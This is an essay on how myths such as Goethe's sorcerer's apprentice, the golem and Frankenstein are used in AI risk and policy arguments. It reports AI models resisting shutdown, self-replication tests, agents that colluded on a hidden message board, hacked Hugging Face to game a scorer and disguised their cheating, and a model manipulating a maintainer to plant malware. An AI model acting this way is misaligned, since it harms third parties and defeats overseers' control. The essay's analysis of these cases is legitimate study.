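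DeepMind's researchers concluded that the models had received conflicting instructions and misjudged which took priority. In most of the runs where Gemini had been warned and did not comply at once, its reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. The researchers did not claim that their wording would work everywhere, and Palisade Research, which ran the original experiments, had tried clearer instructions without completely removing the resistance.

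The critics have a good case that the models lack a survival instinct, but so does the broom filling the cauldron. A model that sabotages a shutdown to finish its maths problems has the same reason as the broom, and in the title of their paper Schlatter and colleagues attribute the behaviour to the incomplete task. One commenter on DeepMind's post objected similarly that avoiding shutdown is useful for almost any goal, and that instructions can only patch such behaviour one case at a time. Another replied that protecting the current task is different from a general tendency towards self-preservation, and that the first is enough to explain the experiments.

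DeepMind's other experiment shows a clearer difference between the models and the broom. When the request to shut down came after they had submitted their answers, all three models treated the job as finished and complied every time. The cauldron broom would not have complied, because it maximises its chance of a full cauldron. A model that maximised its chance of a correct answer in the same way would have had a reason to keep running and check its arithmetic.

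The remaining danger is an unclear order, which Google DeepMind classes as a risk of accidents. Clearer wording helps if somebody has foreseen the conflict, but the researchers point out that a user can hardly be sure an instruction covers every situation an agent may meet.

### Making copies

The British government's AI Security Institute tracks whether AI models have the skills they would need to copy themselves across the internet. The tasks it sets them include passing the identity checks for financial services and buying computing power from a cloud provider. On eleven of these tasks, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time.

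The tasks are simplified versions of the real actions, and AISI thought the models of that time were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. A system would have to complete several stages in a row without anybody noticing. If there were four independent stages, each with a 60 per cent chance of success, it would complete all four about 13 per cent of the time. In the tests, the models did best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves on new machines and stay there.

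AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate, or that it would try to without being asked. The test is therefore more informative when models fail, because a model that can't do the separate tasks probably can't replicate. Rising scores make the test less reassuring, but they don't prove that a model can combine the tasks.

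Min (2026), in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*, reported a Palisade experiment in which models carried out the whole process of hacking a computer and copying themselves onto it, for what the researchers believed was the first time. The models were instructed to do this, and the test machines were deliberately vulnerable. Outside experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were less concerned about AI running wild than about criminals using agents to automate familiar kinds of attack.

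Their worry is closer to Goethe's poem than to the cauldron example, in which the broom builds its helpers unprompted. In the poem a person makes the second broom by accident, and in Palisade's experiment people asked for the copies. The results from AISI and Palisade show what models can do when somebody sets them the task, but give little indication of whether they would choose to copy themselves as a means to something else.

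### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on real systems belonging to another company, Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructed their part in it. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and meant each to work alone. Some of the exercises were unintentionally impossible. Agents that got stuck on them looked for ways to cheat, and in doing so some discovered one another and set up a message board. From 8 to 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

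The agents seem to have broken into another company's systems mainly to learn how the exercises' automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. They had already found a general way to produce the answers within hours of setting up the board. But in the running notes that such models produce as they work, they wrote that the scorer would also check how they had got the answers and would fail anyone who had cheated. METR's understanding is that OpenAI had never put that check in place, so the answers would have passed.

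Soares's broom behaves a little like this when it keeps pouring in case "full" means slightly above the brim. In both cases, the work continues after the job could have ended because the worker isn't sure the result will count. The agents had a better reason to continue than the broom, since they had read a paper about the exercises and drawn a reasonable conclusion from it.

According to METR, the agents also recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assigned tasks. They joined because they expected the research into cheating to be useful and were generally inclined to help their peers. This is the best evidence so far for Bensinger's distinction, because the agents understood, at least in outline, what their operators would have wanted and still acted against it. They were far from superintelligent, so it seems that a system can cause real damage, even when it knows better,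 well before it reaches that level.

Other parts of the incident do not fit the tale:

- OpenAI started all the agents itself, and none of them needed to copy itself for there to be a crowd. The apprentice at least made his second broom by mistake.
- The agents coordinated. Goethe's two brooms carry water side by side and never exchange a word, whereas one of these agents sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. The agents had conventions for claiming a job or vetoing somebody else's, and quarrelled anyway.
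- Some agents risked failing their own exercises to get information for the rest, often after other agents had put pressure on them. A broom that cared only about its own cauldron would not do this, though many of the volunteers thought that they had already disqualified themselves.
- The apprentice nearly drowns in the water he ordered. OpenAI had ordered solutions to some exercises, and the harm fell on a company that had ordered nothing.

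It was not much of a revolt, either. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary by one of the investigators, says that the agents put a lot of work into disguising their cheating but only rarely seemed to want to deceive human beings. They were trying to fool the scorer. The main model involved, which OpenAI had not released, was what the company called its "highly-persistent internal model", a description that also fits the broom. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity.

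These findings come from three investigators who spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining about 1,300 records of agents at work. Because the records were so long, the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, so the totals are approximate. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and had the right to remove confidential information, though they say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. They did not investigate how training produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances.

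The attack did not end the way the story does, with the sorcerer returning to stop the broom. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents' runs stopped at once, including those of all the main coordinators that METR had identified, and METR doesn't know why. The attack had also produced little that helped with the scorer, and activity declined. On 13 July Hugging Face cut off the agents' access. According to OpenAI, agents continued to compromise its internal systems after that date, and had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. OpenAI noticed something wrong only on 19 July, so the comfort that METR took from its monitoring in June looks premature.

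Unlike the apprentice, OpenAI could presumably have stopped the runs it had started, but it found out too late, like the owner of Wiener's bottle factory.

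## What do writers use the stories to argue today?

The Foundation for American Innovation compared the attack on Hugging Face with Goethe's poem a month later. By then, it reported, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot had, like OpenAI, disclosed AI systems breaking containment, and Britain's AI Security Institute had documented ten cases of AI systems taking unsanctioned actions on the internet during its own tests. In one case, Anthropic's model Mythos tried to get malware into an open-source project by manipulating its maintainer.

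The Foundation took the apprentice's panicked orders and the blow of the axe from the story. The incidents don't match these very closely. The broom ignores an order to stop, whereas these systems ignored limits on where they could go, and nobody in the incidents the Foundation lists made matters worse by trying to stop a system, as the apprentice does with the axe. Even a perfect match wouldn't settle which policy to adopt, because somebody who agrees that AI alignment is in the apprentice's position could want a ban, more research or just better alarms.

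Other writers disagree about who or what is to blame for the flood in the sorcerer's apprentice story, and they base their policy recommendations on their answers.

### One boy or a whole network

The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks the old stories go wrong by blaming one person. His book *Nexus* (2024) begins with the Greek myth of Phaethon, a boy who learns that his father is the sun god Helios and demands to drive the sun's chariot to prove it. Helios warns him that no human can control the horses, but gives in. The sun veers off course, scorches the vegetation and kills many living things, until Zeus knocks Phaethon out of the sky with a thunderbolt. Harari then retells Goethe's poem and takes its lesson to be that people should never summon powers they cannot control. He says we have ignored the warning, and that our drones, chatbots and other algorithms amount to billions of enchanted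 brooms.

The policy "never summon powers you cannot control" is hard to follow. The apprentice believed he could control the broom, and he discovered his mistake only by enchanting it.

Harari complains instead that the fables offer no advice about what to do next except to wait for a god or a sorcerer. He calls this an extremely dangerous message because it encourages people to give up responsibility. He also thinks that both stories misunderstand power. In each of them, one person acquires a great deal of it, and hubris and greed corrupt him. Harari argues that real power comes from large numbers of people cooperating, often held together by a shared fiction. He points out that most Germans in 1933 were not psychopaths, so individual wickedness does not explain why they voted for Hitler, and he concludes that our problem is "a network problem."

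Putting the right people in charge of AI companies isn't enough to make AI safe. A company full of modest, careful people could still build something it can't control if its staff, investors and rivals all believe that somebody else will build it first.

Harari's argument is less convincing as a reading of the two stories. Even in his version, the apprentice isn't greedy and only wants to get out of a chore. Phaethon could not have taken the chariot without Helios, who knew better than anyone what would happen but handed over the reins because his son kept asking. Father and son are already a small network, in which the expert gives way under pressure. The tales don't all promise a rescuer, either. Nobody ever turns off the mill that grinds salt at the bottom of the sea, and Zeus stops Phaethon's chariot by killing him. Harari gives a reason to distrust saviours, but his discussion of the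 fables doesn't cover what a government should require of an AI developer.

### Better wishes and better switches

Raghavan and Schneier argue that the trouble starts with the wish. One of their examples is Tithonus, a man in Greek myth who receives immortality but not youth, and withers away without being able to die. Their modern cases include an AI agent that ran into a problem during a routine task at a company in April 2026 and deleted the company's database and all its backups. They also imagine an AI insurance agent that is told to clear a backlog of claims and denies every one.

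They think nobody can word a wish carefully enough. Their conclusion is political, and they reach it by asking who makes the wish and who has to live with it. Powerful people have always made wishes on behalf of others, they write, and the main change with AI is that wishes come true faster and fewer people have to agree first. They therefore want the public to have a say. Nobody needs to have studied molecular biology to hold a view on drug prices, and they think the same goes for AI. Salesmen also called the tractor, the sewing machine and the industrial robot inevitable, but laws, unions, standards, courts and public opinion shaped them all in the end, usually after a lot of preventable damage.

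The history of sewing machines and tractors supports this policy better than the genie stories do. Midas makes a wish for himself, and a union could not have helped him with it. But Raghavan and Schneier's argument is really about his daughter, who had no say in the wish and also turns to gold in their retelling.

Raghavan and Schneier are less convincing when they write that AI systems cannot yet grasp the unstated context that makes a request sensible. A LessWrong post, *alignment is proven tractable* (2026), quotes a passage that pairs Midas with the sorcerer's apprentice, then draws the opposite conclusion. According to the post, nobody could convey to a computer ten years ago what their words meant and what they actually preferred, and now they can. The July attack suggests that both sides are partly wrong. The agents recognised that the attack lay outside their tasks, which Raghavan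 and Schneier's claim would not predict, but they joined it anyway, which is a problem for the post's argument. If other systems behave like this, teaching them to understand people better will not be enough to prevent it.

Two Jewish commentators draw different policies from the legend of the golem of Prague. Rabbi Richard Baroff, writing in the Atlanta Jewish Times, focuses on the end of the story, when Rabbi Loew in effect switches the golem off like a robot. Baroff asks whether we could correct our own machines in time, and switch them off if safety required it. He recommends proceeding carefully, wisely and with humility. Few people would disagree with that advice, but it would be hard to enforce.

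Michael M. Rosen, a lawyer attached to the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues in the Washington Examiner's *What we can learn about AI from Jewish myth* that people should welcome AI as, in his account, the ancients welcomed the golem. He also wants "some sort of kill switch", even if a catastrophe is very unlikely. Otherwise he prefers voluntary guidelines that AI companies and industry organisations would adopt and enforce themselves, because he believes many regulatory schemes would "unduly shackle the golem".

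The kill switch comes from the legend, but the voluntary guidelines do not. Rosen stresses that the golem's maker was able and willing to end its existence when he had to. Yet Elijah of Chełm waited too long and Loew forgot about the Sabbath, although neither man would have lost revenue by stopping his golem.

Rosen's other example, the dybbuk, weakens his argument. A dybbuk is a spirit that possesses somebody and amplifies a bad trait, such as heresy or dishonesty in business. Its benevolent counterpart, the maggid, inspires scholars, and Rosen argues that machines should likewise bring out the best in us. But in his description, the rabbi and other members of the congregation have to identify the trait and drive the dybbuk out. They examine the possessed man on behalf of the whole community, which looks much more like regulation than like asking him to draw up his own guidelines.

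### The maker who ran away

In "Love Your Monsters", an essay about ecology, the French sociologist Bruno Latour (2014) argued that Victor Frankenstein's sin was abandoning his creature, not making it, as people tend to think. When the two meet on a glacier, the creature says that it was benevolent and good until misery made it a fiend. A reader may want to discount some of this because the creature is pleading its own case, but Victor had fled the laboratory as soon as the creature moved, before it had done anything wrong.

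Latour concluded that people who repent of inventing things are confessing a small sin to hide a larger one. He applied this to the precautionary principle, which allows officials to act before scientists are certain. France adopted it after a scandal in the 1980s, when the authorities waited for experts to agree and hundreds of patients received blood contaminated with HIV. Many of its supporters and opponents think it forbids people from doing anything until they have proved it harmless. Latour took it to mean that people remain responsible for the unexpected consequences of what they do, and that somebody has to follow those consequences to the end.

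For an AI company, this would mean continuing to watch a system after releasing it and repairing what it breaks. The Conversation's *What can be done about our modern day Frankensteins* described OpenAI, then still known as an initiative of Elon Musk's, as closer to what Latour had in mind because it set out to develop safer AI. That aim did not guarantee careful oversight, as OpenAI took days in July 2026 to notice what its own agents were doing to another company.

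The slogan is also easy to misuse. The Breakthrough Institute's *The Monsters of Bruno Latour* summarised the essay as advice to love and raise technologies as though they were children. When Latour (2015) spoke at a meeting of ecomodernists, environmentalists who put their hopes in technology and modernisation, he doubted that they had understood his argument. He compared their programme to an electronic cigarette, which lets a chain smoker keep smoking with his doctor's support. An AI company could likewise take "love your monsters" as permission to make more of them. Suchman, in *Frankenstein's Problem*, an address for the novel's 200th anniversary in 2018, shared Latour's interest in care but pointed out that care is ambivalent too, since parents can be devoted to a child who terrorises the neighbours.

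In his 2015 talk, Latour had Frankenstein cry that he will never again be an apprentice sorcerer, "or something to that effect". Mixing the two stories hides a difference between them. Goethe's apprentice stays in the flooding house and keeps trying to stop the broom, whereas Frankenstein abandons his creature. If anyone in the poem leaves a dangerous thing unattended, it is the sorcerer, so Latour's lesson about abandonment would apply to the one character whom most other writers trust.

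### The strawberry picker

In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) argued that tech companies behave like the runaway AI in Elon Musk's strawberry example. The AI's job is to pick strawberries, and as it makes itself more effective, it destroys civilisation and covers the Earth in strawberry fields. The example is a variant of Bostrom's paperclip machine. Chiang saw the same pattern of exponential growth and destruction of competitors in tech companies, with no pause to consider whether this is a good idea. He called the missing ability insight. The people who run corporations presumably have it, he argued, but capitalism doesn't reward them for using it.

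Chiang observed that we expect governments to provide through regulation what companies lack, and that the internet was almost entirely unregulated. He found it ironic that people wanted to align AI with human goals when nobody had ensured that Facebook's or Amazon's goals were aligned with the public good. He worried about the market power of Google, Facebook and Amazon, which escaped antitrust scrutiny because they did not raise prices for consumers. He ended by asking companies to wake up and behave better than the machines they fear, which is a weak remedy given his own explanation that the market rewards them for not doing so.

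The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied to Chiang in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He accepted that companies resemble a superintelligent machine. People at Facebook know that human beings enjoy meeting offline, he wrote, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge, and a superintelligent machine might be in a similar position. He denied, however, that the resemblance counts against the danger from AI. Fusion power plants would resemble stars in many ways, and nobody concludes that they will never be built. Chiang had also suggested that Silicon Valley was unconsciously projecting its own vices onto machines. Alexander answered that the theory of dangerous AI came from Bostrom at Oxford and from Yudkowsky, and that tech billionaires took it up later.

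Several readers objected that Chiang was writing about capitalism and had offered no argument that AI is safe. This is mostly fair, but he had also written that the fears need not reflect a real threat, and that a superintelligence might just as well be a benevolent genie. A comparison with corporations can't support those claims. He later argued directly against the idea that programs will design better versions of themselves without end, in a *New Yorker* article that Olsen describes in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, and that argument doesn't depend on the comparison.

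Another of Alexander's readers pointed out that both dangers can exist at once, because the organisations most likely to build a very powerful AI are corporations that want money. In an essay quoted by Schneier on Security's *Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI* (2023), Chiang compared AI to the management consultancy McKinsey and asked a question that covers both dangers: how can we keep AI from becoming one more tool that companies use to cut costs regardless of the harm? In this version of the story, the broom does exactly what its owner wants and still harms other people.

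### Whose slaves?

*Robot Makes Free* (2023), by the philosopher Daniel Nemenyi, starts from the word "robot", whose Czech root refers to drudgery and forced labour. It traces Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* back to "The System", a story Čapek published with his brother Josef in 1911. The boss in that story complains that "every thought is insubordination" and says the worker must become a machine, turning like a wheel. Nemenyi reads the play as returning to this idea after a world war had made millions of working men into killing machines. Its robots are the workers such a boss would want. The humans in the play are hardly freer, because the shareholders care only about dividends and governments buy armies of robots to put down uprisings.

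Another scholar, Louis Chude-Sokei, takes *R.U.R.* to express an imperial fear of slave rebellions, and puts *Frankenstein* in the same tradition. Nemenyi disagrees, arguing that if Čapek had wanted white audiences to side with the humans, he would have made the humans morally better than the robots who exterminate them. This doesn't settle the matter, because people can fear a revolt and also suspect that they deserve it.

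Nemenyi places Wiener on the side of the workers too. In May 1950 Wiener gave a prologue to a student performance of *R.U.R.* at MIT, with the help of Palomilla, a motorised buggy that steered towards or away from a torch. He told the audience that people must understand machines, or the machines will take the bread from workers' mouths. A few days later he said that American labour would soon be so superfluous that the country would have to nationalise whole industries.

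Nemenyi argues that Wiener was concerned about people using others as if they were machines, and never about an autonomous machine enslaving people. Nemenyi's main evidence is the gadget worshiper, who wants subordinates with no initiative. "Never" is too strong, because Wiener warned about learning machines and the nuclear button, and told the same MIT audience that we might become the machines' slaves. But Nemenyi is right that a large part of Wiener's worry was about employers, and an off switch would not address that part. If the humans in *R.U.R.* went wrong by wanting workers who could not object, better control over the robots would only have given them more of what they wanted. The relevant policies concern jobs, ownership and who takes responsibility for a decision.

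### What the apprentice never had to deal with

Goethe's apprentice has no rivals, so he could have prevented the flood by leaving the broom alone. The Foundation's list of incidents names four AI companies, and one careful developer can't prevent the harm that others might cause. Butler's manufacturers, who fall behind if they stop improving their machines, illustrate this problem better than anyone in the poem. Solving it calls for laws or agreements that bind all the competitors, and sometimes more than one country.

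The apprentice also has no financial reason to keep the broom working. Once the tub is full, he wants it to stop more than anybody else does. A company may still be earning money from a system that other people want switched off, and it may be the only one able to switch it off. This is a problem for both Rosen's voluntary guidelines and Latour's idea of makers as devoted parents, because both rely on the maker to act against its own interest. Of the old stories, the Norwegian tale is the most relevant to competition law, because the man who sells the mill gets paid twice when the buyer can't turn it off.

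The apprentice's flood harms only him and his employer, but AI systems can harm parties who had no part in starting them, such as Hugging Face and the people who lost their places in the gym class that Raghavan and Schneier describe. Phaethon's ride fits these cases better, since the creatures he burned had not asked anybody to let him drive. Harari uses the myth to discuss hubris and doesn't discuss these victims, but harm to bystanders raises questions that a legislator would have to answer about who pays for the damage and whether the people at risk can object beforehand.

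Harari is right that nobody should wait for the sorcerer, but it doesn't follow that nobody can stop a runaway AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* borrows a distinction from the writer Samuel Hammond between an AI that merely misbehaves and a truly rogue one, which has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. While an AI is still on its company's servers, the company can act as the sorcerer, though it may be late, badly informed or reluctant. Policy can improve the company's response by setting out who may order a stop, whether an outsider can insist on one, and who must be told about an incident and how soon. In July it was the victim that finally shut the agents out.

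If an AI escaped its servers and could keep itself running elsewhere, there might be no master left to improve, so any policy would have to work before then.

| Text | Event or figure it uses | Lesson | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation for American Innovation | The broom ignores the order to stop, and the axe doubles it | AI alignment is in this state now | None follows from the comparison itself |
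| Harari | Phaethon and the apprentice lose control, and a god or sorcerer steps in | Power belongs to networks, not to one proud person | Don't wait for a rescuer; no rule for AI attached to the fables |
| Raghavan and Schneier | Midas and others get the wish as worded | Nobody can state everything they mean | Measure the gap; public influence over how people build and use AI |
| Atlanta Jewish Times | Rabbi Loew turns off his golem | Make sure we can correct machines in time | Caution and humility |
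| Washington Examiner | The golem's maker can end it; a community expels a dybbuk | Welcome the creation, but for good purposes | Voluntary industry guidelines and a kill switch |
| Latour | Frankenstein abandons his creature | Stay responsible for what you make | Precaution that follows consequences through (written about ecology) |
| Chiang | An AI turns the Earth into strawberry fields | Corporations already behave like this | Regulation, attention to market power, and better conduct by companies |
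| Nemenyi | Čapek's robots are workers who cannot object | The danger is people using people as machines | No programme for AI; Wiener expected nationalised industries |

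## Can an old story be a reason to fear a new machine?

Harari, Rosen, and Raghavan and Schneier draw different lessons from the old stories, but all assume there is a danger that requires action. People disagree about whether the stories themselves give any reason to believe in that danger. Some hold that tales which keep recurring preserve human experience and so give some reason for fear. Others use the stories only to illustrate arguments that must be justified without them. Some critics of AI risk writing think the stories' age is a reason to doubt the danger, because it shows that the fear is an inherited myth.

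For all of these views, it helps to take the story out of the argument and see which premise, if any, is missing. If none is, the story was an illustration, and a reader who dislikes it can ignore it. Otherwise, the question is whether a story could ever have supplied the missing premise.

### Stories as stored experience

Norbert Wiener came close to treating legends as evidence when he appealed to their accumulated common sense to show that sorcery is dangerous. His claim depends on the legends for the premise that people who gained magical powers usually came to harm. But nobody has ever had such powers, so the legends can't be records of what happened to people who did.

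Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, explains why an invented outcome is a poor substitute for an observed one. According to LessWrong, he coined the phrase in a 2003 talk. Storytellers choose the outcome that makes the best story. Yudkowsky quotes Nick Bostrom, who asked when anybody last saw a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, without warning and with no other civilisation taking over. Bostrom added that this may be much more probable than heroes fighting off an army of robots, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch. Storytellers also have to settle on specific details, even where a forecaster would admit to not knowing. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody in which a hero creeps through an alien spacecraft carrying a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability, a crowbar with 20 per cent and a black discus from Stonehenge with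 45 per cent.

Yudkowsky also objects to starting a discussion from a ready-made scenario. A detailed scenario is extremely improbable at the outset, because it competes with so many others. He treats the future in *The Matrix*, where machines keep people in capsules, as a 100-bit proposition, which means it starts at odds of about 1 to 2¹⁰⁰. Each bit of evidence doubles the odds, so 98 bits raise them to 1 to 4, and nine more raise them to 128 to 1. Nearly all the evidence is needed just to make the scenario worth discussing, and someone who opens by asking whether AI will lead to *The Matrix* has skipped the work of gathering it.

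This objection is weaker against Goethe's broom, because people who cite the broom usually keep only the outline of the story. "Somebody starts a machine and can't stop it in time" leaves out the bath, the hatchet and the spell, and a claim that general needs far less evidence. It also predicts far less, because it doesn't indicate how often this happens, with which machines, or how badly it ends.

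Folk tales also differ from films in that no single author chose the ending. Centuries of retelling don't reliably weed out what rings false, because people pass on the tales they enjoy, and artificial servants that do their jobs make poor plots. In the *Iliad*, golden attendants who can think and speak help the lame god Hephaestus to walk. They behave perfectly, and Homer gives them only a few lines. Modern scholars can have similar tastes. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* (Radanliev, 2026) devotes several pages to Talos, a bronze giant who guarded Crete and was eventually destroyed, but only one sentence to robots of Hephaestus that could obey commands.

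Suppose people give 1,000 orders and ten go badly wrong. If storytellers repeat half the disasters but only one success in a thousand, about five stories of disaster and one of success survive. A listener would conclude that orders usually end badly, even though 99 in 100 went well. In a world ten times as dangerous, about fifty stories of disaster and one of success would survive. The listener would hear mostly warnings in either world, so they would do little to help him tell which one he lives in.

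Some happier stories survive, and anyone who counts the runaway broom as evidence has to count them as well. In Ovid's *Metamorphoses*, the sculptor Pygmalion falls in love with his ivory statue. A goddess brings it to life, they marry, and nobody is harmed. Allen Newell, who helped to create two of the earliest AI programs, found encouragement in fairy tales. Musa Giuliano (2020), in *Echoes of myth and magic in the language of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Newell's hope that with computers "we could build an enchanted land", and reports that Newell thought Wiener and others had exaggerated the dangers.

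The recurrence of these stories is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of the versions are related. Suppose a tale about a runaway servant is twice as likely to arise among people whose servants and tools really do get out of hand. Five independent tales would multiply the odds that they do by 2⁵, or 32, while five versions copied from one another would only double those odds. Goethe took his plot from Lucian, who was making fun of people who believe such stories. Dukas took it from Goethe and Disney from Dukas, and the golem that floods the rabbi's house may owe its flood to Goethe too, so these five versions should count as little more than one.

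### Servants, agents and contracts

The best reply is that the tales record people's experience of delegation. Over thousands of years, people have found that servants overdo things, agents look after themselves, and contracts omit whatever nobody thought of. On this view, the magic is incidental, and the story of the Norwegian mill, for instance, is about buying equipment without the instructions.

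This reply largely answers the complaint that authors make things up, because somebody who invents a magic mill can still know what buyers and sellers are like. But it also makes the story replaceable. The mill supplies the premise that people who hand over a task often fail to foresee what they will get, and a friend's experience of having a kitchen fitted could support that premise too. A large firm's files would be better evidence still, because they include the contracts that went well.

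The argument also needs a reason to think that lessons about human servants apply to machines. Human servants get tired, want wages, fear punishment and can often see when an order is foolish. A machine may do none of these things. That could make it safer, since it would have no reason to steal, or more dangerous, since it might carry out the foolish order. The tales can't settle which, because their magical servants are imaginary, so the evidence has to come from real machines.

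Radanliev takes the delegation reading further than most. He asks what authority people gave each artificial being, how people could interrupt it, and how it fails. Talos circles Crete three times a day and throws rocks at approaching ships. A nail seals the one vein that keeps him alive, and when the sorceress Medea removes the nail, he dies. Radanliev compares this to a security system with a single point of failure. He likens taking the divine name out of the golem's mouth to a shutdown mechanism. He treats Pygmalion's devotion to his statue as an early case of attributing feelings to something that has none.

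These are sensible questions about a real system, although the answers do not always come from the myths. Radanliev writes that Talos can't tell a pirate from a trader or a refugee, and connects this with automated border enforcement. But no trader or refugee appears in the myth as he tells it, so he seems to have read a modern worry about border systems into it.

Radanliev calls the myths thought experiments, not empirical evidence. He argues that a moral agent must have intentions, consciousness and an understanding of right and wrong, and that present AI systems do not qualify. His main conclusion is that responsibility for what these systems do therefore stays with the people who design and deploy them. None of this reasoning depends on Talos, the golem or Pygmalion. A philosopher might dispute his account of moral agency, but would need grounds other than the golem legend.

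Radanliev also claims that AI introduces no fundamentally new kind of moral threat, because the same problem of delegation has recurred throughout history. This claim does rely on the myths, but they are too weak to support it, because they are evidence of how people imagined artificial guardians, not of what happens when people really delegate. He overlooks this difference when he writes that people have wanted to weaponise artificial intelligence since ancient Greece. He cites a silver coin from Phaistos with Talos on it, which is good evidence only that people there had heard of Talos.

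### Illustrations that have to stand alone

Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policy makers, uses the sorcerer's apprentice purely to illustrate how easily untrained and irresponsible people can lose control of powerful forces, "if fantasy is to help us get the point". His argument doesn't depend on the story, because he also cites atomic energy and genetic engineering. These are real technologies, though AI may turn out to be unlike either. He describes how the Asilomar conference called for a voluntary pause in certain experiments with recombinant DNA and offered safety guidelines so that the research could continue.

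Eden mainly objects to critics who attack the plots of films instead of the arguments. Nearly all careful writers on the subject, he says, reject the robot uprising of the *Terminator* films and expect the danger to come from machines that are indifferent to people. Some critics have nevertheless attributed that plot to writers who had tried to distance themselves from it. Every illustration carries this risk, because an opponent can discredit it and believe that he has answered the argument. But if the argument never relied on *The Terminator*, showing that the film is absurd doesn't refute any of the argument's premises.

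Musa Giuliano thinks stories help people reason about new situations. He borrows a comparison from the cognitive scientists Douglas Hofstadter and Emmanuel Sander, who liken inherited concepts to the pitons that earlier climbers have left in a rock face. A fable is one such concept. When somebody meets a situation like the one in the fable, its title comes to mind and saves them from working everything out afresh. Fiction can also work like a flight simulator, where people practise for situations they haven't met.

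Musa Giuliano also points out that Yudkowsky uses fiction himself. Yudkowsky named a novel by Greg Egan as the starting point for his 2004 proposal about how an AI might serve humanity's best interests without anybody specifying them in advance. The same paper cites two science-fiction novellas as examples of results to avoid. Musa Giuliano attributes this to the lure of fiction, but it needn't be inconsistent. A novel can suggest a possibility that nobody had considered, and other evidence can then count for or against it. Kaj Sotala, an AI safety researcher, wondered whether one of the novellas was a fair example because it described an AI whose moral programming breaks down in conditions its designer had not thought about. From this, Musa Giuliano draws a useful distinction between an example that somebody chooses for a reason and one that comes to mind because the film is well known.

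A well-chosen story can even supply the premise that something is possible, since one coherent case, such as "The Monkey's Paw" or Wiener's bottle factory, is enough to show that. But no story can show how likely the thing is, and anyone who wants a government to spend money or stop research needs a premise about likelihood.

### An inherited nightmare

In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published an essay likening alarm about AI to a "moral panic", as Fortune (2023) reported. Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes him as saying that the fear that our own technology will rise up and destroy us is "deeply coded into our culture". Andreessen was blunter in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", on the website of his investment firm, a16z. Under the heading "Lies", he wrote that the myth of Prometheus haunts our nightmares in updated forms like Frankenstein, Oppenheimer and Terminator.

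This may partly explain why people worry. If Andreessen means it as a reason to think they are mistaken, he commits the genetic fallacy by treating the origin of a belief as settling whether it is true. A child who fears dogs because of a fairy tale about a wolf may still be standing in front of a dangerous dog. Fortune points out that AI is core to many of the start-ups Andreessen invests in, but dismissing his optimism for that reason would be the same mistake.

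Without the myth, he still has to show that the fear has no other support. Wiener relied on a program that played checkers, Soares on the arithmetic of a full cauldron, and METR on records of what agents did in July 2026. Anyone who wants to show that AI risk is a myth has to answer all three, and the story of Prometheus doesn't help to answer any of them.

Where a belief came from does matter when nothing else supports it. If the only reason to believe in a danger is that many people fear it, and they all got that fear from the same few films, their agreement is little better evidence than one person's opinion. Andreessen therefore has a fair answer to anyone whose argument rests on how many people are alarmed.

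Reassuring beliefs about machines have origins too. Musa Giuliano cites Pamela McCorduck, an early historian of AI, who wrote that computer sellers spread the idea of computers as "fast morons" that could only follow orders, to make buyers feel comfortable. The sellers' motive doesn't make the idea false. Samuel worked for IBM when he told Wiener something similar, and he still deserved an answer.

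Some uses of these stories also get their history wrong. PRINT's *The Myth of Prometheus is Not a Cautionary Tale* objects to Andreessen's claim, made on a podcast, that the myth focuses on fire as a weapon. In the myth, Prometheus steals fire for human beings and Zeus punishes him, but the fire doesn't turn on anybody. Most stories in which a creation attacks its maker are much younger. Even Musa Giuliano calls *Frankenstein* a retelling of an ancient legend about the rabbi of Prague, although the novel is older than the earliest firm evidence for that rabbi's golem.

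He also reports that Brian Lancaster, who has written on Jewish mysticism, thinks changing attitudes to modern science made the golem dangerous. If Lancaster is right, worries about science helped to shape the legend, and a critic who traces those worries back to the legend partly reverses cause and effect.

Tlili (2025), in *Between Fear and Desire, the "Monster" Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, uses a theory from cultural studies that monsters embody the anxieties of the society that creates them. On this reading, fear of AI is partly fear of ourselves. Tlili does not conclude that people should stop worrying, and one of his examples shows that someone who fears an AI system may well be projecting even though the system has real faults. Facial recognition systems have made more errors with women and people of colour, which he connects with prejudices in the society that supplied the data.

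### What familiarity can do

Familiarity may still make a scenario feel more probable than the evidence allows. Yudkowsky observes that people who had watched the *Terminator* films didn't hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997, the date of the films' nuclear war. Yet when he asks people to suppose somebody has built a very clever AI, they ask whether that led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*. They don't believe the film, but they treat it as a historical case. Yudkowsky has done the same. When somebody cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence about connecting brains to computers, he replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware.

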